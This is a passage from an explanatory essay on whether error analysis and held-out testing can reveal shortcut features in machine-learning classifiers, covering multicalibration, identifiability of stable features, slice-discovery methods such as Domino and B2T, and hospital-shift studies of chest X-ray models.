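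Błasiok and colleagues ask whether ordinary training might produce multicalibrated networks without any audit. They consider networks with *n* nodes and auditors that are smaller networks with *k* nodes. Correcting the large network with the small one gives a network of *n* + *k* + 2 nodes. If the large network's residuals correlated strongly with some auditor, the corrected network would have a much lower loss. But the lowest achievable loss can fall only from 1 to 0 as networks grow, so *k* + 2 extra nodes can reduce it greatly at only a few sizes. At every other size, if a network's loss is close to the lowest possible, its residuals can correlate only weakly with any auditor. Specifically, for any α > 0 and all but at most (*k* + 2)/α values of *n*, every *n*-node network whose loss is within ε of the lowest possible for its size is multicalibrated against all *k*-node auditors, with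 a tolerance of √(α + ε).

The theorem does not require the network to be close to the true probabilities, and it extends to log loss. But its guarantee excludes up to 40,800 network sizes for auditors of 100 nodes, α = 0.0025 and a tolerance of 0.05, although a penalty on network size removes this exception. The theorem also assumes a nearly optimal loss, without showing whether any actual training algorithm reaches one or how many examples it would need. Puli and colleagues' classifier was far from the optimum, with a 70% error rate in one group, so the theorem does not apply to it.

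The guarantee is also weak for small groups. A group that makes up a share *p* of the data and has a mean residual *r* contributes a correlation of *p* × *r*. With a tolerance of 0.05, the theorem puts no limit on the mean residual of a group that makes up 5% of the data. Błasiok and colleagues caution against concluding that low loss automatically makes a network fair, and they knew of no experiment that had measured multicalibration in large networks trained on massive datasets. Their result is a reason to expect few residual patterns in a very well-trained network, but it does not guarantee this for any particular network.

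An audit can also find no problems because the auditor is too weak to detect them. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (2026) shows that estimating a given model's multicalibration error can be computationally harder than learning a multicalibrated model.

Most developers run a much cruder test that compares confidence with accuracy over the whole dataset. A model is calibrated if, for instance, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. In Lin and colleagues' example, the best model on *A* alone, the best on *B* alone and the best on both all pass perfectly. In *The Reliability Paradox*, Bihani and Rayz (2025) measured calibration and shortcut use in five language models that they fine-tuned on eight text classification tasks. They counted a prediction as relying on a shortcut when the words that influenced it most were also among the 5% most strongly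 associated with the predicted label in the dataset. When the models sorted news articles by topic, their confidence differed from their accuracy by only about one percentage point on average, yet between 92% and 97% of their predictions relied on such words.

Bihani and Rayz draw the stronger conclusion that better-calibrated models tend to rely more on shortcuts, but the evidence for it is mixed. On a question-classification task, the language model BERT relied on shortcut words more than the other four models did, and it was also by far the worst calibrated. Their measure also counts as shortcuts some words that most developers would be happy for a model to use, such as "awesome" in a positive review. The news results do support the weaker claim that a well-calibrated model can still rely heavily on words that merely tend to accompany a label.

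### Visible errors without a culprit

A mean residual of zero does not imply a low error rate, and counting mistakes in Lin and colleagues' example can reveal a pattern that the residuals do not show. With the best predictions from both features, the more probable answer is always the one that *B* indicates, so the best classifier gives that answer and is wrong 15% of the time. It errs on 34.6% of the examples in which *A* and *B* disagree and on 5.6% of those in which they agree.

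A search for error slices with a margin of 15 percentage points would flag the disagreements, which make up about a third of the data. A residual audit would not flag them, because the model assigns its answers there a probability of 65.4% and is right 65.4% of the time, so the residuals don't distinguish these examples from ones that are just hard.

The analyst now knows that the model does poorly when the two features conflict, but the slice doesn't show what the developer should do about it, because it looks the same whether *B* is a shortcut or the intended feature. If *B* is a shortcut, the errors come from relying on it. If *B* is the intended feature, the errors are unavoidable because it is right only 85% of the time, and the model is already doing as well as its developer could want. Comparing models doesn't help either. A classifier that follows *A* errs on 65.4% of the same slice,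 so a developer who chose the model with fewer errors there would choose the one that follows *B*. Collecting more examples of this kind from the same source would only confirm that *B* is right in nearly two-thirds of them.

### One table, two processes

Lin and colleagues constructed their table to show that the question cannot be answered from the table alone. They describe two processes that could have produced it. Each process mixes equal amounts of data from two environments, meaning settings in which someone collected data, such as one hospital or one year.

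In the first process, called *A*-stable here, *A* is generated first, and the label equals *A* with probability 75% in both environments. *B* is then a noisy copy of the label that matches it 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In the *B*-stable process, the label equals *B* with probability 85% in both environments, and *A* is the noisy copy, which matches the label 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other.

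| | *A* right | *B* right |
|---|---|---|
| *A*-stable process, environment 1 | 75% | 80% |
| *A*-stable process, environment 2 | 75% | 90% |
| *B*-stable process, environment 1 | 80% | 85% |
| *B*-stable process, environment 2 | 70% | 85% |
| Either process, environments mixed | 75% | 85% |

Once the environments are mixed, the two processes give identical data, including how often both features are wrong. A classifier that follows *B* therefore has the same accuracy, residuals and error slices under both. Suppose that in use the unstable feature matches the label only 10% of the time. The classifier's accuracy then drops from 85% to 10% if the process was *A*-stable, but stays at 85% if it was *B*-stable. The proof from identical outputs compared two models on one distribution, whereas here the same model with the same held-out results can be sound or unsound, depending on which process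 produced the data.

The example is not a freak. Lin and colleagues prove that for any distribution of inputs and labels that arises from such a process with a spurious feature, there is another process that gives the same distribution but has different stable features, at least one of which was spurious in the original. The proof rests on the fact that a joint probability can be split up in any order:

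P(*A*) P(*Y* | *A*) P(*B* | *Y*, *A*) = P(*B*) P(*Y* | *B*) P(*A* | *Y*, *B*)

The left side describes a process that draws *A*, then the label, then *B*, while the right side describes one that starts from *B*. With suitable random noise, each factor becomes a step that could have generated the data, and both processes produce the same table.

The theorem covers only what can be inferred from the inputs and labels, so one of the two processes may still be more believable than the other. A developer who knows that a program coloured some images after the labels were fixed can rule out any process in which the colour produced the label. That knowledge has to come from the dataset's history, because more labelled images would not provide it.

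### The digit experiment

Lin and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits coloured red or green. In an existing dataset called CMNIST, the digit's shape is *A*, the stable feature, and its colour is *B*, the spurious one. They then built a second dataset, MCOLOR, in which colour is stable and shape is spurious. The pooled training data follow the same table in both datasets. In the test data, the spurious feature matches the label only 10% of the time.

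They compared four ways of training. Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the pooled data. Learning from failures (LfF) first trains a shallow network and then gives more weight to the examples it got wrong, on the theory that a simple network will have learned the shortcut. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) uses the environment label of each example to search for features with which the same classifier is optimal in every environment.

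Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021) designed the fourth method, environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), for data without environment labels. EIIL starts with an ordinary trained model, the reference model, and divides the training examples into two artificial environments so that the link between that model's features and the label differs as much as possible between them. It then trains a new model on this division with a method such as IRM. Creager and colleagues prove that if the reference model relies only on the spurious feature, the ideal division separates the examples where that feature agrees with the label from those where it disagrees.

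| Method | Environments given | Test accuracy, shape stable (CMNIST) | Test accuracy, colour stable (MCOLOR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Ordinary training on the stable feature only | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |

Guessing would score about 50%. Every method that used only images and labels did well on one dataset and far worse than guessing on the other. IRM, which also used the environments, did reasonably well on both.

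EIIL's failure is the most instructive because the method is in effect an automated error analysis. With the table's figures, splitting the examples by whether *B* is right leaves *A* right in 75% of each part, so *A* looks stable while *B* goes from always right to always wrong. Splitting them by whether *A* is right makes *B* look stable instead, at 85% in each part. Splitting by the errors of a model that follows one feature therefore always makes the other feature look stable. Ordinary training relied mainly on colour in both datasets, as its test accuracy shows. EIIL started from such a model and discarded colour in both. That was correct in CMNIST but a serious mistake in MCOLOR.

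EIIL can still help. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs where the background usually matches the type of bird, Creager and colleagues report that it improved accuracy in the worst group by 18% over standard training. The assumption that an ordinary model relies on the shortcut was close enough to true there for EIIL to work. Lin and colleagues object that such assumptions are often left unstated and that the training data can't confirm them.

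### Breaking the tie

An audit that cannot separate *A* from *B* in the mixed data can do so with environment labels, by comparing each model's mean residual across environments. The model on *B* alone predicts 0.85 when *B* is 1. Under the *A*-stable process, the actual frequency is 80% in one environment and 90% in the other, so the mean residual for these examples is −0.05 in the first and +0.05 in the second. The model on *A* alone has a mean residual of zero in both. Under the *B*-stable process, the two models' results are swapped.

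This works only if the environments differ in how often *B* is right. If *B* had been right 85% of the time in both, it would have looked as stable as *A*. Even a feature that is stable in two hospitals may fail in a third. Creager and colleagues note that IRM's guarantees need restrictive assumptions, such as linear data and many environments, and that in one careful comparison on image tasks, neither IRM nor related methods consistently beat ordinary training.

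Developers often lack environment labels but have other records, such as the time or place of each photograph. Lin and colleagues propose a method, ZIN, that uses such a record to divide the data. They prove that it finds the stable features if two conditions hold (along with some technical assumptions), and that it fails without those two conditions. First, the record must add no information about the label once the stable features are known. Second, for every spurious feature, some way of dividing the data by the record must make the feature's link to the label differ between groups.

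In a simulation, the stable feature was right 90% of the time. The shortcut was right 99.9% of the time in the first half of the period and 70% in the second. ZIN, given only the time of each example, reached 85.4% accuracy in the worst of four test environments. IRM, given the true environments, reached 85.5%, while ordinary training reached 57.3% and EIIL 16.8%.

On real data, accuracy depended heavily on the quality of the record. One task was to recognise smiles in celebrity photographs, which the researchers had selected so that smiling correlated with gender. Ordinary training scored 47.6% in the worst test environment. ZIN did no better than that with one extra annotation per photograph, such as whether the person looked young, but it reached 63.5% with four annotations and 67.3% with seven. IRM scored 75.0% with gender itself. In another task, models learned to classify land cover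 from satellite data outside Africa and were tested on Africa. Location was a better record than climate (66.1% against 62.5%). Lin and colleagues' explanation is that climate breaks the first condition, because it helps to predict what grows somewhere and so adds information about the label. EIIL scored 64.8% with neither, so its assumption apparently suited this task fairly well.

The inputs and labels again can't fully establish whether a record meets the conditions, because the first condition refers to the stable features that the method is supposed to find. Card's study of wages has the same weak point, since it assumes that living near a college affects wages only through education. With one outside variable for one doubtful input, the residuals can't test this assumption, because the corrected regression makes them uncorrelated with that variable whether or not the assumption is true.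 A second outside variable makes a partial test possible. When the textbook chapter treats living near a public college and living near a private one as separate variables, the test finds no conflict between them (*p* = 0.37). But if both kinds of college tend to be in counties where wages are higher anyway, the two variables would give estimates that agree but are both wrong.

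## When the held-out data contain counterexamples

The hardest shortcuts to detect are those that never fail, like the metal token that matched the diagnosis in every scan. Most real shortcuts do fail sometimes, as when a waterbird stands on land or a technician forgets the token. A random held-out set should contain a proportionate number of these counterexamples, correctly labelled, and a model that relies on the shortcut will get at least some of them wrong. An analyst who reviews the mistakes can then notice what they have in common. This is a good objection to the claim that error analysis misses shortcuts, and it holds for many of them.

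Whether error analysis finds a shortcut depends mainly on how many counterexamples the held-out data contain. If there are none, the shortcut causes no mistakes there, so examining the mistakes can't reveal it. If counterexamples are common, they can form an error slice large enough for a person or a program to find. If they are rare, the shortcut may cause only a handful of mistakes, scattered among many unrelated ones. How strongly the model relies on the shortcut also matters, because a model that relies on it only partly will still get many counterexamples right.

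### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and shows up clearly on an X-ray. A drain therefore predicts the diagnosis well, but it is useless for finding untreated patients.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a model trained on 112,120 public chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its false alarms and missed cases and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the drains in the test set and found them in 80% of the pneumothorax scans. The other 20% were counterexamples.

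The model's overall AUC had looked respectable at 0.87. AUC is the probability that the model scores a random scan with the disease above a random scan without it, and 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without one. When the model predicted a pneumothorax, it was right 90% of the time if there was a drain and 60% if there wasn't. The model therefore did worse on patients who hadn't been treated with a drain, and they most needed the diagnosis because an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

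Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found much the same pattern with a simple program. It grouped the pneumothorax scans by the network's internal features using k-means, an algorithm that puts each example in the group whose average is closest. Drains appeared in 17% of the scans in a group with many errors and 84% of those in a group with few. The method was less useful on a collection of bone and joint X-rays, where metal hardware appeared in 29% of the images in the high-error group and 26% of those in the low-error group.

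The drain case shows that error analysis on ordinary held-out data can expose a dangerous shortcut without a second hospital or edited images. It did require someone who knew what a drain was for, and a search beyond the recorded attributes, because the dataset had no label for drains. Slicing by recorded attributes is standard in medicine, according to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), but *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that the failures that matter to doctors don't always match the metadata that developers have.

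### How Domino finds a slice

Reading a model's mistakes takes an expert's time, and since about 2020 researchers have tried to automate it. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) presented a three-step method that later work still uses for comparison.

Domino first turns each held-out image into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar inputs get similar lists. For photographs it uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million image-text pairs to embed images and text in the same space. The embedding of a photograph of a bird among trees should be close to that of the phrase "a bird in a forest".

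The second step looks for clusters with a mixture model, which treats the data as a blend of several overlapping groups. Each group *j* has a share of the data, a typical position and spread for its embeddings *z*, and its own frequencies for the true labels *y* and the model's predictions *ŷ*. The likelihood of one example is

Σⱼ P(*j*) · P(*z* | *j*) · P(*y* | *j*)^γ · P(*ŷ* | *j*)^γ

and the fitting procedure adjusts the groups to make the likelihood of the whole dataset as high as possible. The exponent γ sets how much the labels and predictions count. At zero, Domino would group images by appearance alone. With a high value (the researchers used 10), it prefers groups whose members also share the same kind of mistake. It fits 25 groups and keeps those in which the labels and predictions differ most. Suppose that 95% of a group are waterbirds, but the classifier calls only 20% of them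 waterbirds. The differences for the two classes are 0.75 each, so the group scores 1.5. A group with 95% waterbirds and 93% waterbird predictions scores 0.04, and Domino would drop it.

In the third step, Domino describes each remaining group in words. It averages the group's embeddings and subtracts the average embedding of the group's most common class, which largely removes the features shared by that whole class, such as all waterbirds. Then it searches thousands of candidate phrases for the one whose embedding best matches the difference.

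This procedure examines only inputs, labels and outputs. CLIP adds outside knowledge about which images look alike, but Domino still reports a group only if there is a gap between its labels and predictions.

### A benchmark of visible faults

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 settings, each with a dataset, a trained model and a known slice on which that model did badly. The data were photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In 706 settings, the model did badly because of a feature correlated with the label. The others involved rare subgroups or wrong labels. Domino found the known slice in 36% of the settings, and earlier methods found it in at most 23%.

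So the best method at the time missed nearly two-thirds of the faults known to exist. True performance may be somewhat better, because a method that missed the known slice may have found another real fault in the trained model instead.

For correlated features, a confusion matrix, which is a much simpler tool, often did as well or better. It is a table that counts how often the model gave each answer for each true label, and with two classes, two of its cells contain mistakes. Eyuboglu and colleagues included a baseline that only split the data into the matrix's cells. This baseline beat Domino's mixture model on photographs with correlation slices, and they suggest that inspecting the matrix may be enough when the correlation is strong. This would work for Li's shortcut rule, whose only mistakes are counterexamples, though somebody would still have to look at the examples in a cell and recognise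 what they share.

Another result suggests that shortcuts are among the easier faults to cluster. The 2026 chest X-ray study mentioned above points out that networks learn to ignore nuisances such as small differences between scanners, so clustering by a network's own features may not separate the images that such a nuisance affects. But a network has to represent any shortcut it relies on. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that the trained classifier's own features were generally much worse than general-purpose embeddings for finding slices in photographs, but the gap was far smaller for correlated features.

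All these figures depend on how settings were selected for the benchmark. The model's accuracy had to be at least 10 percentage points lower on the slice than elsewhere, and the correlation between feature and label ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. If both labels and both values of the feature are equally common, the feature points to the right label in 60% to 90% of examples, and the other 10% to 40% are counterexamples. A shortcut that never fails has a correlation of 1 and no slice on which the model could do badly, so it could not enter the benchmark, and the 36% does not measure a developer's chance of finding it.

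The methods also struggled at the other end of the range, where slices are weak. A weak slice for a correlated feature has plenty of counterexamples, but the feature is of little use to the model, so the model presumably gets few of them wrong.

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) turn this selection into a rule in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*. They argue that a benchmark for methods that remove shortcuts is valid only if ordinary training produces clear differences in accuracy between groups. The standard deviation of accuracy across groups was about 13 percentage points on Waterbirds and 0.65 points on ImageNetBG, one of the benchmarks they reject. The rule makes sense for comparing these methods, since they can't improve a group that has no problem. But a shortcut without counterexamples produces no gap either, so the shortcuts in the field's standard datasets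 are ones that error analysis has some chance of finding.

### Counting the mistakes on Waterbirds

Waterbirds is an artificial dataset of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto oceans, lakes or forests (*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, 2019). In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. In the official validation and test sets, each type of bird is split evenly between the two backgrounds. *Mind the GAP* (2024) counts 240 counterexamples among the 4,795 training images (5%) and 599 among the 1,199 validation images (50%).

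The official validation set is therefore not held-out data in the sense of the argument, because it doesn't come from the training distribution. A method that finds the background shortcut there has had ten times as many counterexamples, relative to the size of the set, as a developer with an ordinary random split. Konforti and colleagues noticed this problem and put together a new validation set with roughly the training proportions. They report a standard network's accuracy in each group, from which one can work out the approximate number of mistakes:

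| | Images | Accuracy | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 2,722 | 99.4% | 16 |
| Landbird on water | 155 | 83.2% | 26 |
| Waterbird on land | 44 | 75.0% | 11 |
| Waterbird on water | 775 | 96.1% | 30 |

The network is nearly 98% accurate overall. Counterexamples are about 5% of the images but 45% of the mistakes, so an ordinary random split does leave evidence of this shortcut. The evidence is clearer among the landbirds. Of the 42 landbirds that the network misclassified, 26 were on water, and anyone looking through them would probably notice. Of the 41 misclassified waterbirds, only 11 were on land. The rest were on water, where waterbirds usually are. Yet the network errs on 25% of waterbirds on land and only 4% of those on water. An analyst who looks only at the mistakes could easily miss this difference, because finding it requires comparing them with the images that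 the network classified correctly.

### Naming the shortcut from the mistakes

Bias-to-Text, or B2T, makes that comparison automatically. Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, run a captioning model on the misclassified images of one class and extract the words that recur in the captions. Each word *a* then gets a score:

*s*(*a*) = sim(*a*, wrong) − sim(*a*, correct)

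Here "sim" is the average CLIP similarity between the word and a set of images. Words such as "bird" and "species" fit the misclassified and the correctly classified images equally well, so they score near zero. For the waterbird class, "bamboo" scored 2.85, and the classifier did poorly on the images most similar to that word. Across keywords, the score had a correlation of −0.95 with a measure of accuracy on the matching images.

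In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, B2T produced the word "man" for misclassified blond people. The classifier had learned to associate blond hair with women, so "man" describes the people for whom the shortcut fails rather than the shortcut itself. B2T also found problems that nobody had built into the data. In ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, it produced "flower" for ants that a classifier had mistaken for bees. Bees are often on flowers in such pictures, and the misclassified ants on flowers revealed that association.

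B2T could not have found the flower shortcut without those ants. Its score requires misclassified images that differ from correctly classified ones in the relevant feature. If every ant in the held-out data were on bare ground, "flower" would not appear in the captions of misclassified ants, even if the classifier relied heavily on flowers. And if the classifier made no mistakes, the first term of the score could not be computed.

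The words these methods use to describe a group of errors can also mislead. Konforti and colleagues applied B2T and Domino to a group of women whom a classifier had misclassified as men. B2T's explanation was "native", and Domino's was "man". Both methods get their words from other models, which have their own biases.

### Newer methods

Konforti and colleagues avoid borrowed vocabulary by using a concept bottleneck model, a classifier that first predicts properties people can name, such as "medium size" or "lake", and then derives the label from those predictions alone. Their method, CB-SLICE, uses only the misclassified examples. It identifies the properties that would change the model's answer most if reversed, clusters the mistakes by the model's scores for those properties, and names each cluster after the properties that define it.

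The usual measure of success is Precision@10. For each known slice, this is the share of the ten top-ranked examples in the best-matching discovered group that belong to the slice. On the Waterbirds split with the training proportions, CB-SLICE scored 0.78 and 0.83 on two classifiers trained in different ways, while Domino scored 0.72 and 0.62 on the same classifiers. On CelebA, CB-SLICE scored 0.92 and 0.84, while Domino scored 0.63 and 0.64.

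CB-SLICE can also separate the shortcut from other causes. The bottleneck models classified about 80% of the landbirds on water correctly, so water alone doesn't explain the errors on the others. In one group of mistakes, the model wrongly predicted "medium size" for landbirds, and about 94% of the birds with that annotation are waterbirds. CB-SLICE requires a list of properties and labels for them. If the list for chest X-rays omitted drains, CB-SLICE could not identify them as a cause.

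Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, start from guesses instead of clusters. A language model uses general knowledge to list reasons why a vision system might fail at its task, and infers others from captions of the data. A second model, which handles images and text, then estimates how well each guess fits each part of an image. GH-ESD keeps a guess if the error rate rises as the fit gets closer. This suits object detectors, whose mistakes often depend on relations such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". On a new benchmark of such mistakes, GH-ESD reached a Precision@10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2, the best earlier method. The guesses from general knowledge scored 0.62 by themselves, while those inferred from the data scored 0.21.

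General knowledge has an advantage over clustering because it can suggest a shortcut before any mistake has occurred. But GH-ESD discards a guess unless errors in the labelled data support it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that statistical analysis may not reveal failures that the evaluation data underrepresent. Their benchmark has the same limit as Domino's, since three experts defined its slices by studying mistakes that existing models had made. In a second test, on systems that trace the outlines of objects, GH-ESD found a match for 20 of 21 known slices. The exception was surfboards on land, which the tested system missed, apparently because it relied on surrounding water to recognise them. This is a clear example of a shortcut, but one failure is too little to generalise from.

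The same paper reports a perfect Precision@10 of 1.00 on Waterbirds for both GH-ESD and Domino. Domino had scored only 0.53 on an ordinary network in the study by Konforti and colleagues. The balance of the validation data may explain part of the difference, but the two studies also used different models. Scores on Waterbirds are also a poor guide to scores on other data. On NICO++, a collection of photographs of animals, plants and vehicle routes in six kinds of setting, Domino scored between 0.24 and 0.27, and GH-ESD between 0.64 and 0.69.

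### When counterexamples are rare

Suppose that a shortcut fails in a fraction *q* of cases, and that the held-out set has *n* examples drawn at random. The chance that the set contains no counterexample at all is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

If the shortcut fails once in 1,000 cases, a test set of 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of containing no counterexample. With 3,000 examples the chance falls to 5%, and with 10,000 it is negligible. If the shortcut's failure rate is *q*, a developer needs about 3/*q* examples to be 95% sure of having at least one counterexample.

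An analyst needs to see more than one counterexample to notice a pattern. The test set of 10,000 should contain about 10. Suppose the model gets all of them wrong and errs on 5% of everything else. The shortcut then accounts for 10 of about 500 mistakes. An analyst who reads 100 of these mistakes, picked at random, has an 11% chance of seeing none of the 10 and a 28% chance of seeing exactly one. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues warned about this kind of subgroup, noting that an audit may overlook cases that are rare but medically important.

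The standard benchmarks are much kinder. CelebA's blond men sound rare, at under 1% of the validation images, but there are 182 of them.

Software doesn't easily solve the problem, because many methods deliberately avoid small groups, since most tiny clusters of mistakes are noise. Spotlight, one of the methods that Eyuboglu and colleagues compared with Domino, searches for regions of high loss, with a recommended minimum size of 2% of the validation data. In a set of 10,000, that is 200 examples. Even if all 10 counterexamples fall in one such region, and the other 190 examples have the usual 5% error rate, the region has about 20 mistakes. Its error rate is then 10%, which is too low to pass a margin of even 10 percentage points. CB-SLICE has no fixed minimum, but when it ranks slices for a person to inspect, it multiplies the score of a slice with *N* examples by 1 − exp(−*N*/τ), where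 the user sets the constant τ. With τ at 50, a slice of 10 would keep only 18% of its score.

The number of other mistakes matters as much as the number of counterexamples. In one test by Konforti and colleagues, a model had to add two handwritten digits, and 90% of the images showing two ones were red. Only 25 of the 3,775 validation images showed two ones and were not red. One of the bottleneck models got all 25 wrong. It made only about 100 other mistakes, so the shortcut caused a fifth of the total, and CB-SLICE found it. Likewise, if the model in the example above erred on 0.1% of the other images instead of 5%, the shortcut would account for half of its roughly 20 mistakes. A rare shortcut is therefore easier to spot in an accurate model, as long as it fails on some of the held-out data.

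### Small slices and many guesses

Even an analyst who has all 10 counterexamples together may not be able to tell which shortcut they contradict, because 10 images can have a lot in common by chance. Suppose that captions record 100 unrelated properties, such as daylight, a visible sky or a single object, and that each occurs in 70% of images. The chance that all 10 images share a particular property is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so about three of the 100 properties will be common to all 10 by chance. The analyst has to distinguish the property that matters from these.

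Searching many slices adds false alarms. In the object-detection benchmark, HiBug2 reported 3,666 slices, nearly all of them combinations of two or three attributes, and only 36% matched a known fault. GH-ESD reported 102, of which 74% matched. If somebody tested 3,666 groups at the usual 5% significance level and none had a real problem, about 180 would still appear to have one.

A stricter test removes most false alarms but can also miss a rare shortcut. Suppose the model relies on the shortcut only partly and gets 5 of the 10 counterexamples wrong, when its error rate elsewhere is 5%. In a group of 10 chosen in advance, five or more errors would occur by chance about once in 16,000 times, which is strong evidence. But the simplest correction for 3,666 tests divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so the shortcut would be detected only if chance would produce the result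 less than once in 73,000 times. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is a milder correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the slices reported. Zhang and colleagues found that one version of GH-ESD performed well under it, though experts had already recognised the slices in their benchmark as systematic.

The analyst can avoid the correction by testing a single suspected slice on fresh data. But if a shortcut fails once in 1,000 cases, finding another 10 counterexamples by random sampling means labelling about 10,000 more examples. An analyst who already suspects a particular shortcut can look for counterexamples elsewhere or make them, with a small fraction of the effort.

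## What shifted test data reveal

The usual way to get more counterexamples is to test the model on shifted data, which come from a source where the link between some feature and the label differs from the link in training. In the official Waterbirds test set, for example, counterexamples are so common that relying on the background noticeably lowers a model's overall accuracy.

Not every change of source helps. Write *P* for the training distribution, *Q* for the new one, *Y* for the label, *Z* for the intended feature and *S* for the shortcut. A revealing shift satisfies

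*Q*(*Y* | *Z*) = *P*(*Y* | *Z*)  and  *Q*(*Y* | *S*) ≠ *P*(*Y* | *S*)

Under the first condition, the intended feature predicts the label as well as before. Under the second, the shortcut's link to the label has changed, and that link must weaken or reverse to cause mistakes. Suppose the background predicts the correct label for 95% of the birds in training and 60% in the new data. A model that relies on the background loses 35 percentage points of accuracy, while one that relies on the bird's shape loses none. But if the new photographs are also blurred, so that shape drops from 95% to 60% as well, both models lose 35 points and can no longer be distinguished by the drop.

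The size of the shift matters too. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) uses coloured digits in three groups. Colour correlates strongly with the label in two of them, named +90% and +80%, and in the opposite direction in the third, −90%. Models trained with standard methods were accurate on the first two groups and did poorly on the third. A developer who tested only on the +80% group would have had little reason to suspect a shortcut. This fits Li's two-feature model, in which a shortcut rule still outperforms the intended feature as long as the shortcut's correlation stays high enough.

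### Familiar backgrounds and new ones

A tester can change the backgrounds of photographs by reshuffling those from training, so that waterbirds appear in forests and landbirds on lakes, or by using backgrounds the model has never seen, such as deserts. Unseen backgrounds don't point to the right label, but they are also unfamiliar, which may interfere with the model's recognition of the bird.

*Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) separates the two effects using photographs of faces. A model trained only on people with black hair became less confident in its predictions for people with grey hair. Hair colour was the same for everyone in training, so it predicted nothing and can't have been a shortcut in the sense used so far. In the other experiment, hair colour was correlated with gender in training, and the test data reversed the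 correlation. The model's predictions also reversed, which is direct evidence that it relied on hair colour. *OoD Bench* (2022) calls the first kind of change a diversity shift and the second a correlation shift, and points out that much of the research on generalisation has used datasets dominated by diversity shift.

ImageNet-9, a test based on ImageNet, controls for the unfamiliarity of edited images by comparing two sets with replaced backgrounds. In one set, the new background comes from an image of the same class, and in the other, from an image of a random class. Any oddity from cutting and pasting affects both sets, so the difference in accuracy reflects the link between background and label. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, report a difference of 5.2 percentage points for ResNet-50, a standard network.

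### Pneumonia at a third hospital

Developers rarely have test data this tidy. In medicine, they usually test on patients from another hospital and hope the shift reveals any shortcuts. The pneumonia model that used metal tokens comes from the best-known study of this kind, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018). The researchers had 158,323 chest X-rays from three hospital systems: the US National Institutes of Health, or NIH (1.2% with pneumonia), Mount Sinai in New York (34.2%) and a hospital network in Indiana (1.0%). They trained a model on X-rays from the first two and kept those from Indiana for testing.

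The network had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai together, and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. The researchers also tested a rule that ignored the image and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate. Its AUC on the joint test set was 0.861, higher than the network's in Indiana.

The trivial rule does so well because AUC compares pairs of patients, one with the disease and one without. At the rates above, about 73% of the pairs in the joint test set match a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia against an NIH patient without it. Knowing the hospital is enough to rank all of those pairs correctly. The network's AUC was much lower within each hospital (0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH), where knowing the hospital doesn't help.

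The network did about as well in Indiana as it did within Mount Sinai, so the drop came from a joint score that had been inflated from the start, not from the network becoming worse at reading lungs. Networks trained on one hospital system alone did no better in Indiana (0.725 for NIH, 0.756 for Mount Sinai), though all these estimates are rough because Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia. An analyst who thought to split the original held-out data by hospital could have found the inflation without any external data, so the Indiana data were mainly useful to people who had not thought of that split.

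To show that the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues put together five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each system. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, but the rate within each system varied from set to set.

| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at NIH | AUC, joint held-out data | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
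| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

With equal rates, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the joint held-out data. Across the sets, the Indiana score falls each time the joint score rises. The Indiana estimates are too uncertain for this pattern to prove much by itself, but in all four sets with unequal rates, the gap between the joint and Indiana scores is larger than chance would explain.

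Removing the metal tokens would not have solved the problem. A network trained to recognise the hospital system correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Using X-rays from only one hospital system would not have solved the problem either. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department every time, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand.

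### COVID-19 and shortcuts that travel

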